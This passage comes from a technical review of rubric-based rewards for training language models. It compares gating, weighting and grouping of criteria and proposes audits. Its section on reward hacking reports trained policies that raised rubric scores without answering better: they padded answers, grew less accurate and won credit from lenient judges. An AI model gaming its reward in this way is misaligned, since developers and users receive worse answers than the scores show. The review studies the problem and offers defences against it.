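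Compared with a reward that checks only the final answer, this one raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 on three sets of training data. The model scored 73.5 before training.

These gains can't be credited to the gate, because Yu and colleagues didn't train a model on the same criteria without it. Their ablation tests only the model that marks the criteria. Normally that model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the right one. When the model judged such criteria by itself, the share of criteria it wrongly credited rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for answers that never stated a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for answers written to fool it.

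The gate may also be stricter than intended, because it uses scores that have been stretched within each group. Suppose the passing mark is 0.5 and a group's scores on one essential criterion run from 0.92 to 0.98. The method stretches that range to 0.5 to 1, so a score of 0.95 becomes 0.75 and counts as partial. If the same happens on a second essential criterion, an answer nearly perfect on both gets a reward of 0.

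*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against gates. It compares a hard gate it calls "Veto" with plain weighted sums on six tests of conversation, writing, science and health advice.

| Model | Gate | Equal weights | Weights chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 58.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.4 |

The gate scored three to five points lower with every model. Most of these tests measure general quality, and few of the mistakes in them would be fatal, so discarding partial credit loses a lot of useful information when there are few serious failures to prevent. The averages don't show whether the gate made serious failures rarer.

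A gate is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each essential criterion that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a gate with five essential criteria gives zero reward to 23% of the answers that meet all five. Gates therefore suit a short list of severe failures that a judge can recognise reliably.

### Choosing the weights

In the table above, equal weights did nearly as well as weights chosen by GPT-4o. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) found much the same for agents, models that act by calling tools. Their rubric covers tool choice, tool inputs, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. They compared fixed weights for these four parts with weights that a language model set for each case. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with fixed weights, and usefulness scores differed by at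 most a point in either direction.

Writing separate weights for each case therefore seems to add little, although Loye and colleagues used such experiments to help choose the fixed weights, which may have biased the results towards fixed weights. The fixed weights differ between harmful, sensitive and harmless requests, and the criteria still vary from case to case, so the result doesn't support using one rubric for everything.

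The reward built from separate parts did work better than coarser rewards. Training Qwen3-8B with the rubric lowered its average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while training with a single safe/unsafe verdict lowered it to 26.0%. Usefulness was about equal under the two rewards. The gap in risk was much smaller for Qwen3-14B, which scored 24.8% with the rubric and 27.7% with the single verdict.

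Parts of a rubric can also compete, as Wu and colleagues' error models did. Loye and colleagues removed the part about tool inputs, which was meant to improve safety, and the safety score rose by 6.2 points while usefulness fell by 3.8. A developer can't predict from a criterion's name how it will affect the policy.

Changing the weights during training can make rare failures count for too little. Huang and colleagues propose multiplying each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is how fully the group's attempts already satisfy it. This gave the best average for all three of their models. But suppose seven of eight attempts are safe and one contains a lethal dose. If all attempts count equally, P for safety is 0.875 and the multiplier is 0.016. A criterion that the attempts half satisfy has a multiplier of 0.25, so safety loses influence relative to that criterion by a factor of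 16, even though one of the attempts is lethal.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also shifts weight towards criteria that the policy often fails, but it limits the shifts so that a merely desirable criterion can't outweigh a comparable essential one. A developer who uses changing weights needs a similar rule or a fixed minimum weight for severe failures.

### How policies game a rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from medical and science rubrics by what they require. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%,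 while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

In the medical run with the stronger training judge, a panel of three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when grading without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original model's, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

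Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on the weighted sum. It trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Results for the trained models are averages of three runs.

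| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Critical criteria count three times | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |

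The policy trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

Tripling the critical weights didn't help, which fits the ten-criterion example. These rubrics have 20 to 30 criteria, so a policy could still make up for missing a critical one by meeting three or four easy ones. The experiment didn't test much larger weights, which might still help.

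Giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall mark did just as well, and so did a version of the rewritten groups that gave partial credit. The evidence therefore favours judging related criteria together, whether or not credit depends on meeting all of them. No version came close to the untrained model's 54.1. All of them still rewarded extra material, and even the policy trained on the rewritten groups wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's.

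Combining the marks more carefully can't help if the marks are wrong. Fan and Yoon describe a rubric that required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it credit for asking. They call this "vacuous credit". To measure it, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that satisfied the criterion. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so deleting the required content lowered the rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points more.

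Their remedy scores each criterion three times: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion gets the lowest of the three scores, so 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.1 rather than their average of 0.6. Removing these evidence checks, along with a related cap on unsupported answers, lowered results by 1.2 points on a hard set of health questions and 2.6 points on questions about dental X-rays. Each version was run only once, so these differences may be due to chance. The same judge also makes all three judgments, so it can still mark missing content as present.

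### Checks before, during and after training

A developer can find some of these problems before training by editing a few hundred answers and rescoring them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with 300 medical cases. Deleting the most important advice lowered the weighted-sum reward by only 0.9 points, while a paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. A developer who gets similar results should change the reward before training a policy on it.

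During training, the developer should plot the score on each criterion, because the total can hide a collapse in one of them. With the weights and changes that Mahmoud and colleagues report, the total rises by about 13 points, and it would still have risen by about 9 if the policy had stopped satisfying the avoidance criteria altogether. The developer should also track how often the gate closes and how many groups have identical rewards. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into one all-or-nothing criterion, about two thirds of groups gave no signal.

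These scores need a second judge, since the policy may be exploiting the first. Mahmoud and colleagues tested 300 prompts every 25 steps and had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Checks should start early, because appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps in one set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

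After training, the developer should count each kind of failure in the old and new policies on the same prompts, because the pass rate can stay almost the same while the failures change. Liu and colleagues reported tests passed, overlong answers and programs with errors separately in their programming experiments. With each reward normalised separately, adding a reward for error-free programs cut the share that crashed or didn't compile from 13.2% to 2.5% on one benchmark. The share of tests passed barely moved, from 65.8% to 65.6%, and overlong answers rose from 14.3% to 15.8%.

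Multiplying each count by how much harm that kind of failure does, as in the earlier audit, shows whether the new policy does less harm overall. Detecting changes in rare failures takes many prompts. A developer needs about 12,000 answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 0.2% to 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level. If prompts written to provoke unsafe answers raise those rates to 10% and 20%, about 200 answers from each policy are enough.
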